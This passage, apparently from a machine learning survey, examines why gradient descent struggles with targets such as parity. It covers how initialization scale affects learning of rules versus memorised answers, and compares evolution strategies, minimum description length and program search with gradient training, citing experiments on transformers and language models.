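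The theorem applies only to a version of f padded with irrelevant inputs, so that it has slightly more than n inputs (n^(1+ε), for any ε above zero). The proof first shows that if the alignment is negligible, f has almost no correlation with products of a few bits. It then uses the symmetry described earlier, by which a fully connected network that can learn f can also learn f with its inputs in any other order. The padding is needed because reordering the inputs of the original f may not produce any new functions. For example, the parity of all ten bits of a ten-bit input is the same in every order, but with padding to 100 inputs, it becomes one of about 17 trillion possible ten-bit parities.

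Researchers can measure the alignment without a formula for the target by running untrained networks on labelled examples and averaging the results. In experiments by Abbe and colleagues, which included convolutional networks, lower alignment generally went with lower accuracy after training. But sampling can't establish that an alignment is negligible, because distinguishing an alignment of 10^−12 from zero takes about 10^12 examples.

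### Weights of plus or minus one

The theorem doesn't cover the parity of all the bits, since that function has no irrelevant inputs. Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Learning High-Degree Parities*, show that whether gradient descent learns this parity depends on the distribution of the starting weights. If every weight in the first layer starts at +1 or −1 at random, a two-layer network learns the parity of all d bits, or of all but a fixed number of them, with perfect accuracy in polynomial time. If the weights start as Gaussian random numbers, noisy gradient descent on a two-layer network does no better than guessing unless it runs for exponentially many steps. The proof of this negative result covers only the loss −y·f(x).

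This qualifies Abbe and Boix-Adserà's earlier result that such networks can weakly learn parities of nearly all the bits. They used starting weights of +1 and −1.

A small calculation explains the difference. Take a unit with four inputs and weights of ±1. Its sum w1·x1 + … + w4·x4 depends only on how many of the four products are −1:

| Products equal to −1 | Share of inputs | Sum | Parity of the products | Output (negative sums become 0) |
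| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1/16 | 4 | +1 | 4 |
| 1 | 4/16 | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| 2 | 6/16 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| 3 | 4/16 | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1/16 | −4 | +1 | 0 |

The parity of the products alternates as their sum goes down, so the sum determines it. Multiplying this parity by a fixed sign, w1·w2·w3·w4, gives the parity of the inputs. The average of the unit's output times the parity of the products is (4 − 8)/16 = −1/4. For an even number of bits d, the size of this average is roughly 0.4/√d, or 0.057 for 50 bits, which is easy to detect. The second layer then only has to combine many such units, and with enough of them, one exact gradient step on the output weights is sufficient.

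With Gaussian weights, the 2^d inputs generally give 2^d different sums, and odd and even inputs are mixed together along the line. To see how much signal is left, replace the unit's output by the cosine of π/2 times its sum. With an even number of bits and weights of ±1, this cosine is exactly the parity or its negative. With other weights, its correlation with the parity is, apart from the sign,

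sin(π·w1/2) · sin(π·w2/2) · … · sin(π·wd/2).

Every factor has size 1 if the weights are ±1. Any other weight that isn't an odd whole number gives a smaller factor, and the product of 50 such factors can be tiny. Here is the average square of the correlation for 50 bits when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to weights of ±1:

| Starting weights | Average squared correlation |
| --- | --- |
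| ±1 exactly | 1 |
| ±1 with σ = 0.1 | 0.30 |
| ±1 with σ = 0.2 | 0.009 |
| ±1 with σ = 0.3 | 0.00005 |
| Gaussian only | 6 × 10^−16 |

The ordinary unit can be written as a mixture of waves with different frequencies. With Gaussian weights, the average squared correlation is below 2^−d at every frequency, so changing the frequency doesn't help.

Experiments agree with this. Abbe and colleagues trained a four-layer network with a different loss on the parity of 50 bits. Accuracy fell as σ rose, with some learning at σ = 0.1 and 0.2. With more bits, learning failed at those values too. At σ = 0.1, going to 200 bits would lower the correlation in the table from 0.30 to 0.008. Training also failed when some of the weights started at zero, as expected, because a unit with zero weight on even one bit has no correlation with the parity of all of them. They proved that learning succeeds for σ up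 to about 1/d and fails for σ above some constant, but what happens between those values is still an open question.

To prove the negative result, they compare two gradients at the same weights, one computed with the true labels and one with labels from coin flips. Let ε be an upper limit on the average squared distance between the two, for the starting weights and for the same weights with added noise. After T steps with gradient noise τ, the accuracy is at most

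1/2 + T·√ε / (2τ).

If ε is 2^−100 and τ is 0.001, a million steps can raise the accuracy at most 0.00000044 above one half. The network's weights change almost exactly as they would if the labels were coin flips. This argument doesn't require a family of possible targets. The parity of all the bits is a single known function, so a statistical query learner could output it without making any queries, but gradient descent from Gaussian weights still can't learn it.

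Starting weights of ±1 help only when nearly every input affects the answer. They don't help with learning the parity of an unknown half of the bits, and neither does any other starting distribution that treats all the inputs alike.

### Small weights and large weights

For less extreme tasks, researchers have mostly studied the size of the starting weights. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions*, draw them from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation

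d_in^(−γ),

where d_in is the number of inputs to the layer. A larger γ means smaller weights. With 2,048 inputs, the usual γ of 0.5 gives a standard deviation of 0.022, while γ = 1 gives 0.0005.

The test task uses four tokens called anchors, each standing for an operation: 1 means "add 5", 2 means "add 1", 3 means "subtract 2" and 4 means "subtract 8". The input contains a number followed by two anchors, with irrelevant numbers around them. For "30, 1, 2", the hidden intermediate step is 30 + 5 = 35, and the answer is 35 + 1 = 36.

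Training includes 14 of the 16 possible pairs of anchors with correct answers. The pair 3, 4 always comes with a wrong answer, for which the network has to subtract 6 instead of 10. The pair 4, 3 never appears. After training, Zhang and colleagues give the network an input such as "40, 4, 3". If it answers 30, it has learned what each anchor does and combined the two. If it answers 34, it treats the pair like 3, 4.

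The transformers tended to subtract 10 when their initial weights were small. They subtracted 6 when the weights were larger, almost without exception in part of the range. When the weights were larger still, deep networks failed even on pairs from the training data. GPT-2 showed a similar trend.

Zhang and colleagues explain this by counting what a network has to learn. It can learn the four operations, ten pairs of operations if it ignores their order, or a separate answer for every combination of pair and number. A network with tiny weights can at first represent only simple functions, so it tends to learn the four operations before it can represent anything more complicated. The attention patterns in these networks support this explanation. The first layer moves the number to each anchor's position, and the second layer combines the results. In the networks that subtracted 6, the first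 layer merged the two anchors, which lost their order, and the second layer brought in the number.

The paper describes the second solution as memorising, which is a little harsh, because the order of two additions never matters and "treat 4, 3 like 3, 4" is therefore also a rule that fits the whole training set. The experiment shows that small initial weights make the model more likely to learn rules about the separate steps than rules about the pair as a whole.

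They found the same advantage on three artificial language tasks. One was SCAN, where a network translates commands into actions and has to use "turn left" in combinations after seeing it only by itself. The networks with small initial weights also had stronger weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so the results don't separate their effects. *Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning-Based Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, a 2025 follow-up, also recommends the combination, but it examined the internal mechanisms only in small models and on synthetic data.

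### Why rules come first

*An Analysis for Reasoning Bias of Language Models with Small Initialization* (Yao, Zhang and Xu, 2025) mixed two kinds of anchor in one training set. Ten anchors each stood for adding a fixed number. Each pair of the other ten had a random answer, which the network had to memorise. With γ = 0.3, a two-layer transformer learned both kinds at nearly the same speed and made no progress on new combinations of the additive anchors. With γ = 0.8, it learned the additive anchors much faster, including the new combinations.

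Their explanation starts from what a token's embedding, the vector that represents it at the input, can learn at first. With tiny weights, the network's output is nearly the same for every input. In a simplified network, the embedding of token s then changes at a rate proportional to

r_s · (P_s − 1/V),

multiplied by matrices that are the same for every token. Here r_s is how often the token occurs, P_s is the distribution of answers in examples that contain it, and V is the size of the vocabulary. Answers to questions with "add 20" are on average 9 higher than those with "add 11", so the two embeddings soon separate. The anchors with random answers all have nearly the same P_s, so their embeddings stay alike, and the network can't yet tell them apart.

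This mechanism relies on each step being correlated with the answers on its own, and the individual bits of a random parity are not. Starting with small weights doesn't require any particular rule, but it does require one whose parts can be detected one at a time.

### Smaller is not always better

The strongest counter-evidence comes from Ali (2026), *Critical Windows of Complexity Control*, where starting weights at roughly the usual scale were more reliable than smaller ones. Each of eight anchors stands for a random rearrangement of 16 objects, and the network has to apply two in a row. Training covers 45 of the 64 pairs, which gives 720 examples. Ali sets the standard deviation of the starting weights to a multiple of 1/√d_in. When the multiple was 1.1 (a γ of about 0.48 at this width), all 12 runs reached at least 84% accuracy on new pairs. When it was 0.5 (a γ of about 0.67), only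 8 of 12 got above 50%.

In Ali's simplified theory, the part of the network that applies the rule grows at a rate proportional to the square of the scale of the initial weights, while memorising proceeds at the same speed at any scale. Smaller initial weights would then delay the rule, and some runs would end before it took over. This fits the earlier experiments if they ran long enough or had an easier rule to find.

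Weight decay was essential, and its timing mattered. Without it, accuracy on new pairs stayed at 13% to 17%. With weight decay throughout training, accuracy reached 91%. Applying it for only a quarter of training gave 74% to 93% if that quarter fell in the middle, but didn't help if it was the first or last. Ali also reports that delaying an early period of weight decay by just 100 steps raised average accuracy from 15% to 61%. These experiments generally used three runs per setting, so one or two runs could account for much of that increase. The effect also didn't carry over to modular arithmetic, where constant weight decay worked better, or to SCAN, where no schedule led the model to learn the rule.

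### Tests on language models

Hang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning Ability of LLMs*, trained models with 0.9 and 2.4 billion parameters on up to a trillion tokens. They compared the usual settings with smaller starting weights and ten times the weight decay:

| Test | 0.9B, usual | 0.9B, changed | 2.4B, usual | 2.4B, changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
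| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 21.8 | 40.2 | 52.8 | 63.8 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 5.9 | 11.5 | 34.3 | 35.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 57.7 | 67.2 | 70.4 | 76.9 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 49.9 | 52.5 | 60.4 | 64.4 |

Starting weights may not be the main cause of the large gains on GSM8K. In the larger model, γ rose only from 0.5 to 0.58, because smaller weights tended to make the loss spike during training. In tests on a model with 180 million parameters, strong weight decay brought the weights to a similar size whatever their starting scale. Language models normally write out their working on GSM8K, so a higher score doesn't show that they have learned to compute hidden steps.

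*Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (Hang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) studies the starting scale by itself. Raising γ from 0.5 to 1 lowered the loss by 0.05 in a model with 0.1 billion parameters, but by only 0.003 in one with 1.5 billion. The paper traces the smaller benefit in the larger model to two standard settings.

The first is a safety constant in the layers that rescale the network's vectors. These layers divide each vector by

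√(average squared entry + ε),

where ε, usually 0.00001, prevents division by zero. With a width of 2,048 and γ = 1, the average squared entry is about 0.00000024, so ε dominates and the vector comes out at about 15% of its intended size. Reducing ε to 10^−12 lowered the loss of the 1.5-billion-parameter model by about 0.038 with small weights and 0.001 with the usual ones. The second problem was that small weights made the model attend too much to the first token. A gate on the output of each attention head reduced this, and lowered the loss by about 0.047 with small weights, compared with 0.004 with the usual ones.

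After both changes, the model with small starting weights scored 7.6% on GSM8K, compared with 2.7% for the same design with the usual weights. But its score on TriviaQA, which tests factual knowledge, rose almost as much, from 8.8% to 13.0%. At this scale, small starting weights seem to improve learning in general, and the evidence that they favour rules over memorised facts is much weaker than in the anchor tasks.

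The initial weights can also be too small. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to the vector it receives. At the start of training, the layers' combined contribution is about d^(1−γ) times the size of the original vector, where d is the width. For a width of 2,048, this ratio is 45 at γ = 0.5, 1 at γ = 1, and only 0.02 at γ = 1.5. The loss was lowest at γ = 1 and rose at larger values, where the layers add almost nothing at first.

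### Gates that start as wires

Networks of soft logic gates also benefit from starting close to a network that leaves its input unchanged. As described earlier, a node with random starting weights mixes 16 gates whose slopes largely cancel, which shrinks the gradient to a fraction at every layer. Petersen and colleagues therefore use a residual initialisation. Each gate has a score, and its share of the mixture is proportional to e^score. They give a score of 5 to the gate that passes on its first input, a, and 0 to the other 15. The pass-through gate then has a share of

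e^5 / (e^5 + 15) ≈ 0.91,

and each of the others has about 0.006.

Rüttgers and colleagues work out what this does to the gradient. Seven of the eight pairs of a gate and its negation still cancel, but in the remaining pair "a" now far outweighs "not a", so the slope with respect to a is

(e^5 − 1) / (e^5 + 15) ≈ 0.90.

If each layer multiplies the gradient by 0.90, about 1.6% of it is left after 40 layers, compared with the 10^−34 that Petersen and colleagues measured with random initialization. On CIFAR-10, their 23-layer network reached 85.0% accuracy with residual initialization and 76.2% with random initialization.

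The values passing through the network fade in the same way. A node's output is 0.5 + 0.90·(a − 0.5), so each layer brings it 10% closer to 0.5, and after 40 layers an input of 1 has become 0.508. Rüttgers and colleagues consider this helpful. The later layers receive little usable signal until the earlier ones have turned into definite gates, so the network learns roughly from front to back. The researchers also tried starting every node as either "and" or "or", which keeps values closer to 0 and 1, but accuracy was slightly lower.

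A higher starting score would preserve more of the gradient but make the other gates harder to learn, because a gate's score changes in proportion to its share. Raising the starting score from 5 to 10 would reduce each other gate's share from 0.6% to less than 0.005%.

Residual initialisation presupposes almost nothing about the target but, like other changes to the gates, it doesn't help with a random parity.

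### Starting from a program

At the other extreme, someone who knows an algorithm can write it directly into the weights and train from there. Bunel, Desmaison and colleagues (2016) did this in *Adaptive Neural Compilation*, using a soft program machine of the kind described earlier. The learned part is mainly four tables, each with a row for every line of the program, that specify the instruction, the two registers it reads and the register it writes to. Compiling a program means putting a 1 in the right place in every row, and the resulting network runs the program exactly.

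Training can't improve such a network, because its choices are too certain. The slope of a two-way soft choice is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the preferred option. The slope is 0.09 when p is 0.9 but only 0.000001 when p is 0.999999. Bunel and colleagues therefore start from a version in which the correct choice at every step is the most likely, but the others keep some probability.

Their goal was a faster program for a particular kind of data. For example, finding the fifth item of a linked list normally means following four links, but if the lists always lie in order in memory, the program can calculate the position directly. They trained each program from 100 random seeds and counted a run as successful if the new program was still correct on such data and took fewer steps:

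| Task | Steps, original | Steps, best learned | Steps, best by hand | Successful runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read an array entry | 6 | 4 | 4 | 37% |
| Add 1 to every entry | 40 | 16 | 34 | 84% |
| Swap two entries | 10 | 6 | 6 | 27% |
| Find an item in a linked list | 18 | 11 | 10 | 19% |
| Add two numbers | 20 | 9 | 6 | 12% |
| Sort | 38 | 18 | 9.5 | 74% |

In the addition task, the original program added 1 repeatedly, but in some runs the learned program used the machine's built-in addition instruction instead. One program beat the handwritten one by writing to several memory cells at once, each with partial weight, which an ordinary computer can't do.

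Even when training started from a correct program, most runs failed on four of the six tasks. For more complex programs, training found only solutions close to the starting program and often left useless instructions in place. Bunel and colleagues attribute this to gradient descent, which makes small local changes, while a better program may differ in several instructions at once.

### Training away from the right answer

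Further training can also damage a correct program. In *Mind The Gap: Deep Learning Doesn't Learn Deeply*, Saldyt and Kambhampati (2025) compiled two algorithms into graph neural networks. These networks keep a vector for every node of a graph and update it from the node's neighbours. The algorithms were breadth-first search, which explores a graph outwards from a starting node, and Bellman–Ford, which finds the shortest routes from that node. In the smallest version, each vector has four numbers: the distance so far, whether the search has reached the node, the previous node on the route and the node's own label.

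About 500 parameters are enough to run breadth-first search or Bellman–Ford exactly, but training did not find weights that do so. Over 1,024 random starts with networks of this size, the best accuracy was 99.6% for breadth-first search and 88.8% for Bellman–Ford, and the Bellman–Ford result needed a design change that made distances easier to add.

When Saldyt and Kambhampati continued training the compiled networks, average accuracy fell to 81% in one experiment and 82% in the other. The results varied widely with the order of the training data, and the best runs ended at 98% and 100%, so the damage is not inevitable. They note that the hand-written BERT for SimpleLogic problems also drifted away from its correct solution with further training.

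Their plots suggest that the reason is how steeply the loss rises around the compiled weights. Around the learned weights it is flatter, and for breadth-first search it is extremely flat, even though the learned network doesn't follow the textbook algorithm. A simple case shows why steepness matters. If the loss is ½·c·w², one step of gradient descent multiplies w by 1 − ηc, where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.1 and c = 5, an error in w halves at every step. With c = 30, it doubles in size, so even a tiny disturbance drives training away from a perfect solution. Saldyt and Kambhampati also blame the random samples used in training, which supply such disturbances, and the fact that the compiled weights hold each variable in a single number.

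For depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end before going back, they suggest the loss surface leads training towards a poor solution. But they also say their plots for it don't support strong conclusions. Such plots show only a thin slice of a space with hundreds or millions of dimensions.

Compiling an algorithm into the initial weights requires knowing the whole algorithm in advance, so there is nothing left for gradient descent to learn. It can still be useful for speeding up a known program or building one into a larger network. If the aim is only to keep the program, its weights can stay fixed while the rest of the network trains.

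### Starting from another task

Earlier training on an artificial task can also supply the initial weights. For example, the first stage of Cornacchia and Mossel's parity curriculum left the network at chance on ordinary inputs, but gave it weights from which it could soon learn the parity.

That starting point requires easier examples with the same hidden subset. Pretraining can instead use formal languages or simple procedures such as copying and sorting, whose data needn't share the target's details. The target must still reuse some operation that the model learns from the artificial task.

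## Searching without gradients

Instead of following the gradient, an optimiser can use a different update rule, try random changes to the weights, or search through programs rather than weights. These alternatives help when the data contain a usable signal that the gradient misses. When averages over the data contain almost no signal, as with parity, a method that relies on averages does no better than gradient descent.

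### A staircase without a slope

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues built a small task in which the gradient is useless but learning is still easy. The target applies a staircase function u to a hidden weighted sum of the inputs:

y = u(v·x).

The staircase has 55 steps. It never goes down, and it rounds its input down to the nearest level. The learner knows u and has to find v. If it predicts u(w·x), the gradient of the squared loss is proportional to

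average of (u(w·x) − y) · u′(w·x) · x,

where u′ is the slope of the staircase. This slope is zero on every step, so gradient descent never leaves its starting weights.

The remedy is simply to drop u′:

w(new) = w(old) − η · average of (u(w·x) − y) · x.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call this the "forward-only" update and credit it to earlier work by Kalai and Sastry and by Kakade and colleagues. Suppose the levels are the whole numbers, w·x is 2.3 and v·x is 4.7. The prediction is then 2 and the correct answer is 4, so this example adds 2η·x to the weights, which raises w·x as it should. In general, the dot product of the update direction with the error w − v is

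average of (u(w·x) − u(v·x)) · (w·x − v·x).

Because u never goes down, the two brackets can't have opposite signs. As long as some predictions are wrong, the average is positive, and a small enough step brings w closer to v.

In the experiment, this rule was more accurate and trained faster than three more conventional approaches. Replacing the steps with smooth S-shaped curves made training much slower, and some runs failed completely because they started on a wide flat stretch. An ordinary four-layer network learned a reasonable approximation except at the jumps, and a network that treated each level as a separate class blurred the boundaries between them.

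The proof that the rule converges covers only one layer and assumes that u has a limited slope, so strictly it doesn't apply to a staircase with vertical jumps. The rule also depends on the target only through the average of y·x. That average is zero for a parity of two or more random bits, so the rule can't detect which bits the parity uses, even though dropping u′ recovers information that the flat steps had blocked.

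### Evolution strategies

An evolution strategy doesn't need a formula for the slope at all. It makes N copies of a network, adds different random noise to the weights of each, and scores every copy. The weights θ then move towards the noise of the copies that scored well and away from the noise of those that scored badly:

θ(new) = θ(old) + α · (1/N) · (Z1·ε1 + … + ZN·εN).

Here εi is the noise for copy i. The method multiplies this noise by a scale σ before adding it to the weights. Zi is the copy's score after subtracting the population's mean and dividing by the population's standard deviation, and α is the learning rate.

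On average, this update follows the slope of a smoothed score, which is the expected score of a randomly perturbed copy. Suppose there is a single weight θ, and the score is 1 if θ is positive and 0 otherwise. At θ = −1 the score has zero slope. With σ = 1, about 16% of the copies land above zero, and the smoothed score has a slope of 0.24. With σ = 0.1, the noise is too small to reach the step, since a copy would have to be ten standard deviations out to land above zero, so the smoothed score is almost flat too.

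Evolution strategies can therefore train networks with hard gates or other parts that have no useful slope. They also avoid the long products of slopes that make gradients explode in deep or repeated computations.

They don't help with a random parity, because the scores are averages as well. For a network with output p and a target parity h, the average squared loss is

½·(average of p²) + ½ − (average of p·h).

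Only the last term depends on which parity is the target, and the projection argument that bounds the gradient also bounds this term. With many bits, each perturbed copy's score is therefore almost the same whichever parity generated the labels, so the scores can't guide the search. A copy that computed the right parity would score noticeably better, but with 30 bits it would have to find the one correct subset among about a billion.

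*Computational Bottlenecks for Evolvability* (Kanade, 2011) describes a more general version of this limit. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed a model of evolution as a form of learning and observed that parities can't evolve in it, even with uniformly random bits. Vitaly Feldman later proved that the model is equivalent to a restricted form of statistical query learning.

### A noisy copy of the gradient

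In large networks, an evolution strategy may be even closer to gradient descent. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) proves that its average update approaches the ordinary gradient as the number of weights d grows, if the noise scale shrinks faster than 1/√d. The proof also requires the score to be smooth in a small region around the current weights, though the score may have jumps elsewhere.

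Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, compared the two directions in blocks of 16 by 16 weights from a small language model. The average of 8,192 random directions had a cosine similarity of 0.980 to 0.984 with the gradient, where 1 means the same direction. Sampling noise alone would lower the similarity to about 0.98, so the underlying direction is practically the gradient.

This noise is the main cost of the method. If the score is roughly linear near the current weights, Kaya and Hashemi's formula for ordinary Gaussian noise gives

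expected squared error = (d + 1)/N · (squared length of the gradient).

A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix has about 17 million entries, so estimating its gradient with an error no larger than the gradient itself takes about 17 million randomly perturbed copies of the model. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients, computes the whole gradient with one forward pass and one backward pass.

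Sarkar and colleagues made large populations practical by building the noise for each matrix from two short lists of random numbers, which lets the copies share most of their computation. Training became about a hundred times faster for billion-parameter models. According to Kaya and Hashemi, the shortcut increases variance by only 0.098% at a width of 4,096.

Sarkar and colleagues used this method, called EGGROLL, to train a small language model that calculates entirely in 8-bit integers and whose only nonlinear operation is clipping numbers that get too large. Its loss on new text was 3.40 bits per byte, compared with 3.58 for a transformer of the same depth and width that they trained with SGD. This shows that the method can train a network without usable slopes, but the training took 1,048,576 copies per step and about 180 times as many GPU-hours as the transformer.

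### Evolution strategies for large language models

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) found in *Evolution Strategies at Scale* that a population of 30 worked for models with billions of weights, though one would expect it to be useless given the formula for the noise. Their main task was Countdown, in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, 100, 50, 6 and 3 make 950 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. Across seven models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, the evolution strategy raised accuracy by an average of 36.4 percentage points. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that makes a model's better-scoring answers more likely, raised it by 21.4 points at most.

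Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, repeated the comparison with the same evolution strategy code but a different version of GRPO. Two of the models appear in both papers:

| Model | Experiment | GRPO | Evolution strategy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | Qiu and colleagues | 14.8% | 37.3% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | Abdi and colleagues | 56.4% | 53.0% |
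| Llama 3.2, 1B | Qiu and colleagues | 13.0% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | Abdi and colleagues | 37.6% | 15.2% |

For Llama, the evolution strategy scored about the same in both experiments, while GRPO scored nearly three times as high in the second. Much of the advantage that Qiu and colleagues found therefore probably came from a weak GRPO baseline. On three sets of mathematics problems, Abdi and colleagues found that the methods scored within about four points of each other, with GRPO ahead in five of six comparisons.

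Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, also found similar accuracy for the evolution strategy and GRPO, with a 4-billion-parameter model. After 300 steps, the evolution strategy was ahead of GRPO on all four tasks, by 1.5 to 5.2 points. After 100 steps, it was ahead on three but well behind on chemistry questions.

They also explain how such a small population can work. Most directions in weight space hardly affect the task, so noise in those directions does little harm to the score and simply accumulates as a random walk. After T steps, the squared distance from the starting weights should be about

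α²·d·T / N.

With the experiment's settings (α = 0.00075, 4 billion weights, 100 steps and 30 copies), the formula gives a distance of 87. The measured distance was 87.3, whereas GRPO moved the weights by only 1.0. After 400 steps over four tasks, the formula gives 173, and the measured distance was 173.0. Nearly all the movement is therefore random drift.

The drift does affect other abilities. During the four tasks, the model's score on the MMLU exam questions fell from 77.5% to 73.8%, whereas it rose slightly with GRPO. Abdi and colleagues saw a similar decline on a test of everyday reasoning, and it continued after the model had stopped improving at Countdown.

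Evolution strategies also work on somewhat larger models. Sarkar and colleagues trained a model with 14 billion parameters for 12 hours on 32 GPUs, and its score on the 2024 AIME, a school mathematics competition, rose from 13% to 30%. Kaya and Hashemi made the method more efficient by scoring each random direction once instead of both forwards and backwards. In about 29 hours of training, their version raised another 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy on competition problems from 44.7% to 52.8%.

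These are good results for a method that needs only scores, but they provide little evidence about hidden steps, because the models had already learned a great deal from pretraining and could write out their working before answering. The experiments compare evolution strategies with reinforcement learning, and don't test whether either method can find a long internal calculation from answers alone.

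### When the correct network has the wrong score

In the cases discussed so far, the correct solution has the best score but is hard to find. Sometimes an incorrect network scores better, and a stronger optimiser is then more likely to find that network instead of the correct one.

Some strings consist of a number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as aaabbb. A network that predicts the next letter in these strings has to count the a's, and the count is a hidden intermediate step. In this example, each a has a 70% chance of being followed by another a and a 30% chance of being followed by a b, and just one training string has twelve a's and none has more. A correct network gives the first b in that string a probability of 0.3, which adds log2(1/0.3) = 1.74 bits of loss. A network with the extra rule "after twelve a's, always predict b" has no loss on that letter, so its training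 loss is lower than the correct network's, but it fails on every string with more than twelve a's.

The minimum description length principle corrects this by also charging for the size of the network:

total = (bits needed to describe the network) + (bits needed to describe the data, given its predictions).

The second term is the ordinary loss. The extra rule lowers it by 1.74 bits, but writing the number twelve alone takes four bits in binary, so the correct network now has the lower total.

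The length of a description changes in jumps when a connection appears or disappears, so gradient descent can't minimise it directly. In *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (2022), Lan, Geyer and colleagues therefore used an evolutionary search that changes both the weights and the structure of small networks. It found networks for the a's and b's task, for the version with equal numbers of a's, b's and c's, and for addition. Some were simple enough for the researchers to prove them correct for inputs of any length.

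Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) tested the training objective separately from the optimiser in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning Using Minimum Description Length*. They built a correct LSTM for the a's and b's by hand and checked whether it was an optimum of various training objectives. It was an optimum of the description length but not of the usual loss, even when the standard penalties on large weights were added.

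A better objective wouldn't solve parity, because a correct parity network already has the lowest possible loss and a penalty on size doesn't give partial solutions a better score. The evolutionary search has only been shown to work on small networks, so it is much stronger evidence about the objective than about how to train large models.

### Solving for the program

A third approach is to search for a program directly. Gaunt, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2016) designed *TerpreT*, a language for describing program-search problems, to compare ways of solving them. A researcher writes an interpreter and leaves the program it runs unknown. The system can then use gradient descent on a soft version of the interpreter, another numerical relaxation, or either of two constraint solvers to search for a program that fits the examples. Because all four methods are tested on the same problem, differences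 in the results come from the search. The constraint solvers did clearly better than gradient descent.

A constraint solver treats each example as a fact that the program must satisfy, instead of averaging over examples. Parity shows why this matters. Let s1 to s4 be 1 for the bits that belong to an unknown subset and 0 for the others:

| Example | Answer | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1000 | odd | s1 = 1 |
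| 0110 | even | s2 = s3 |
| 0011 | odd | s3 and s4 differ |
| 0100 | odd | s2 = 1, so s3 = 1 and s4 = 0 |

Four examples determine the subset, even though no partly correct guess would have scored better than chance. Gaussian elimination has the same advantage over gradient descent. But one wrong label can leave no solution unless the solver allows for errors. The number of possible programs also grows exponentially with their length, and pictures or ordinary text are hard to express as exact constraints.

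Valkov, Chaudhari and colleagues (2018) combined the two kinds of search in *HOUDINI*. A symbolic search chooses the structure of a program, and gradient descent trains the neural networks inside it. To add up the digits in a list of pictures, for instance, the program could apply a digit recogniser to each picture and sum the results. The search only considers programs in which each function receives the right type of input, so it skips any program that would pass a picture to a function that takes a number.

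HOUDINI also keeps trained networks in a library and reuses them in later tasks. A recogniser trained on single digits can then become part of a counting or summing program, where its output is a hidden step. This helps much as a curriculum does. If the recogniser were trained inside a program that computes a parity, it would get the same weak gradient as the network with the sloping lines.

### Language models that propose programs

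Newer systems use a language model to write the candidate programs. One example is OpenEvolve, an open version of Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. It keeps a collection of programs, uses the model to modify promising ones, scores the results and repeats.

In *Compile Once, Differentiate Everywhere*, Sheneman (2026) combined OpenEvolve with gradient descent. He compiled an interpreter for the programming language Scheme into a network through which gradients can flow. Any Scheme program can then run inside the network, and gradient descent can adjust the program's numbers without changing its structure.

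Sheneman first tested how well different methods recover one to three unknown numbers in six short programs, with ten runs per program. Gradient descent brought the error below the required threshold in all 60 runs. Estimating the slopes by changing one number at a time worked in 50 runs but took 12.5 to 534 times as long. An evolution strategy succeeded in 27 runs, including 26 of the 30 with one unknown number but only 1 of the 30 with two or three.

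This is strong evidence for using gradients when the structure is known and the error changes smoothly with the numbers. It is weaker evidence against evolution strategies in general, because they should be able to fit three numbers, and this one may have been poorly tuned. But the gap was also large on a bigger problem. Sheneman fitted a model of El Niño with 58 to 611 parameters. Gradient descent found stable solutions, while differential evolution, a gradient-free search, never came close to the same fit.

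Gradient descent still can't learn a number that appears only in a condition. In "if x is less than α, return βx, otherwise return γx", it can adjust β and γ but has no slope to follow for α. This is the staircase problem again, so another method has to choose α.

Sheneman also searched for structures, using artificial data on batteries that lose capacity slowly at first and then suddenly start losing it faster. The starting program described a smooth curve that couldn't capture this sudden change. The language model and OpenEvolve produced 600 programs with 119 different structures, and gradient descent fitted the numbers in each. Two of three parallel searches found the formula behind the data. The best program's error on later battery life was 0.0111, compared with 0.0301 for the starting program. A handwritten version of the true formula had an error of 0.0143. The best program and the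 handwritten one can describe the same curves, so the difference between their errors must come from the fitting.

On data from 117 real batteries, the selected program predicted late battery life better than the best handwritten model when given only early data, and equally well when given more. Sheneman then kept the structures but replaced gradient descent with differential evolution for the same computing time, and the errors became 9 to 27 times larger. Each structure had 468 to 702 numbers to fit, so this is a fair test of speed at that scale, but not of what gradient-free search could reach with unlimited time.

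A similar search on influenza data went wrong because of its scoring. To save time, the system fitted each program for only 60 steps, and the winner seemed to beat a standard epidemic model. When both were fitted for 300 steps, they tied.

Scores also limit what this kind of search can find. On a parity problem, partial solutions score no better than chance, so the score gives no more guidance for small edits to a program than for small changes to the weights. A language model can avoid this problem by proposing Gaussian elimination, because people worked out that method and the model learned it from their writing.
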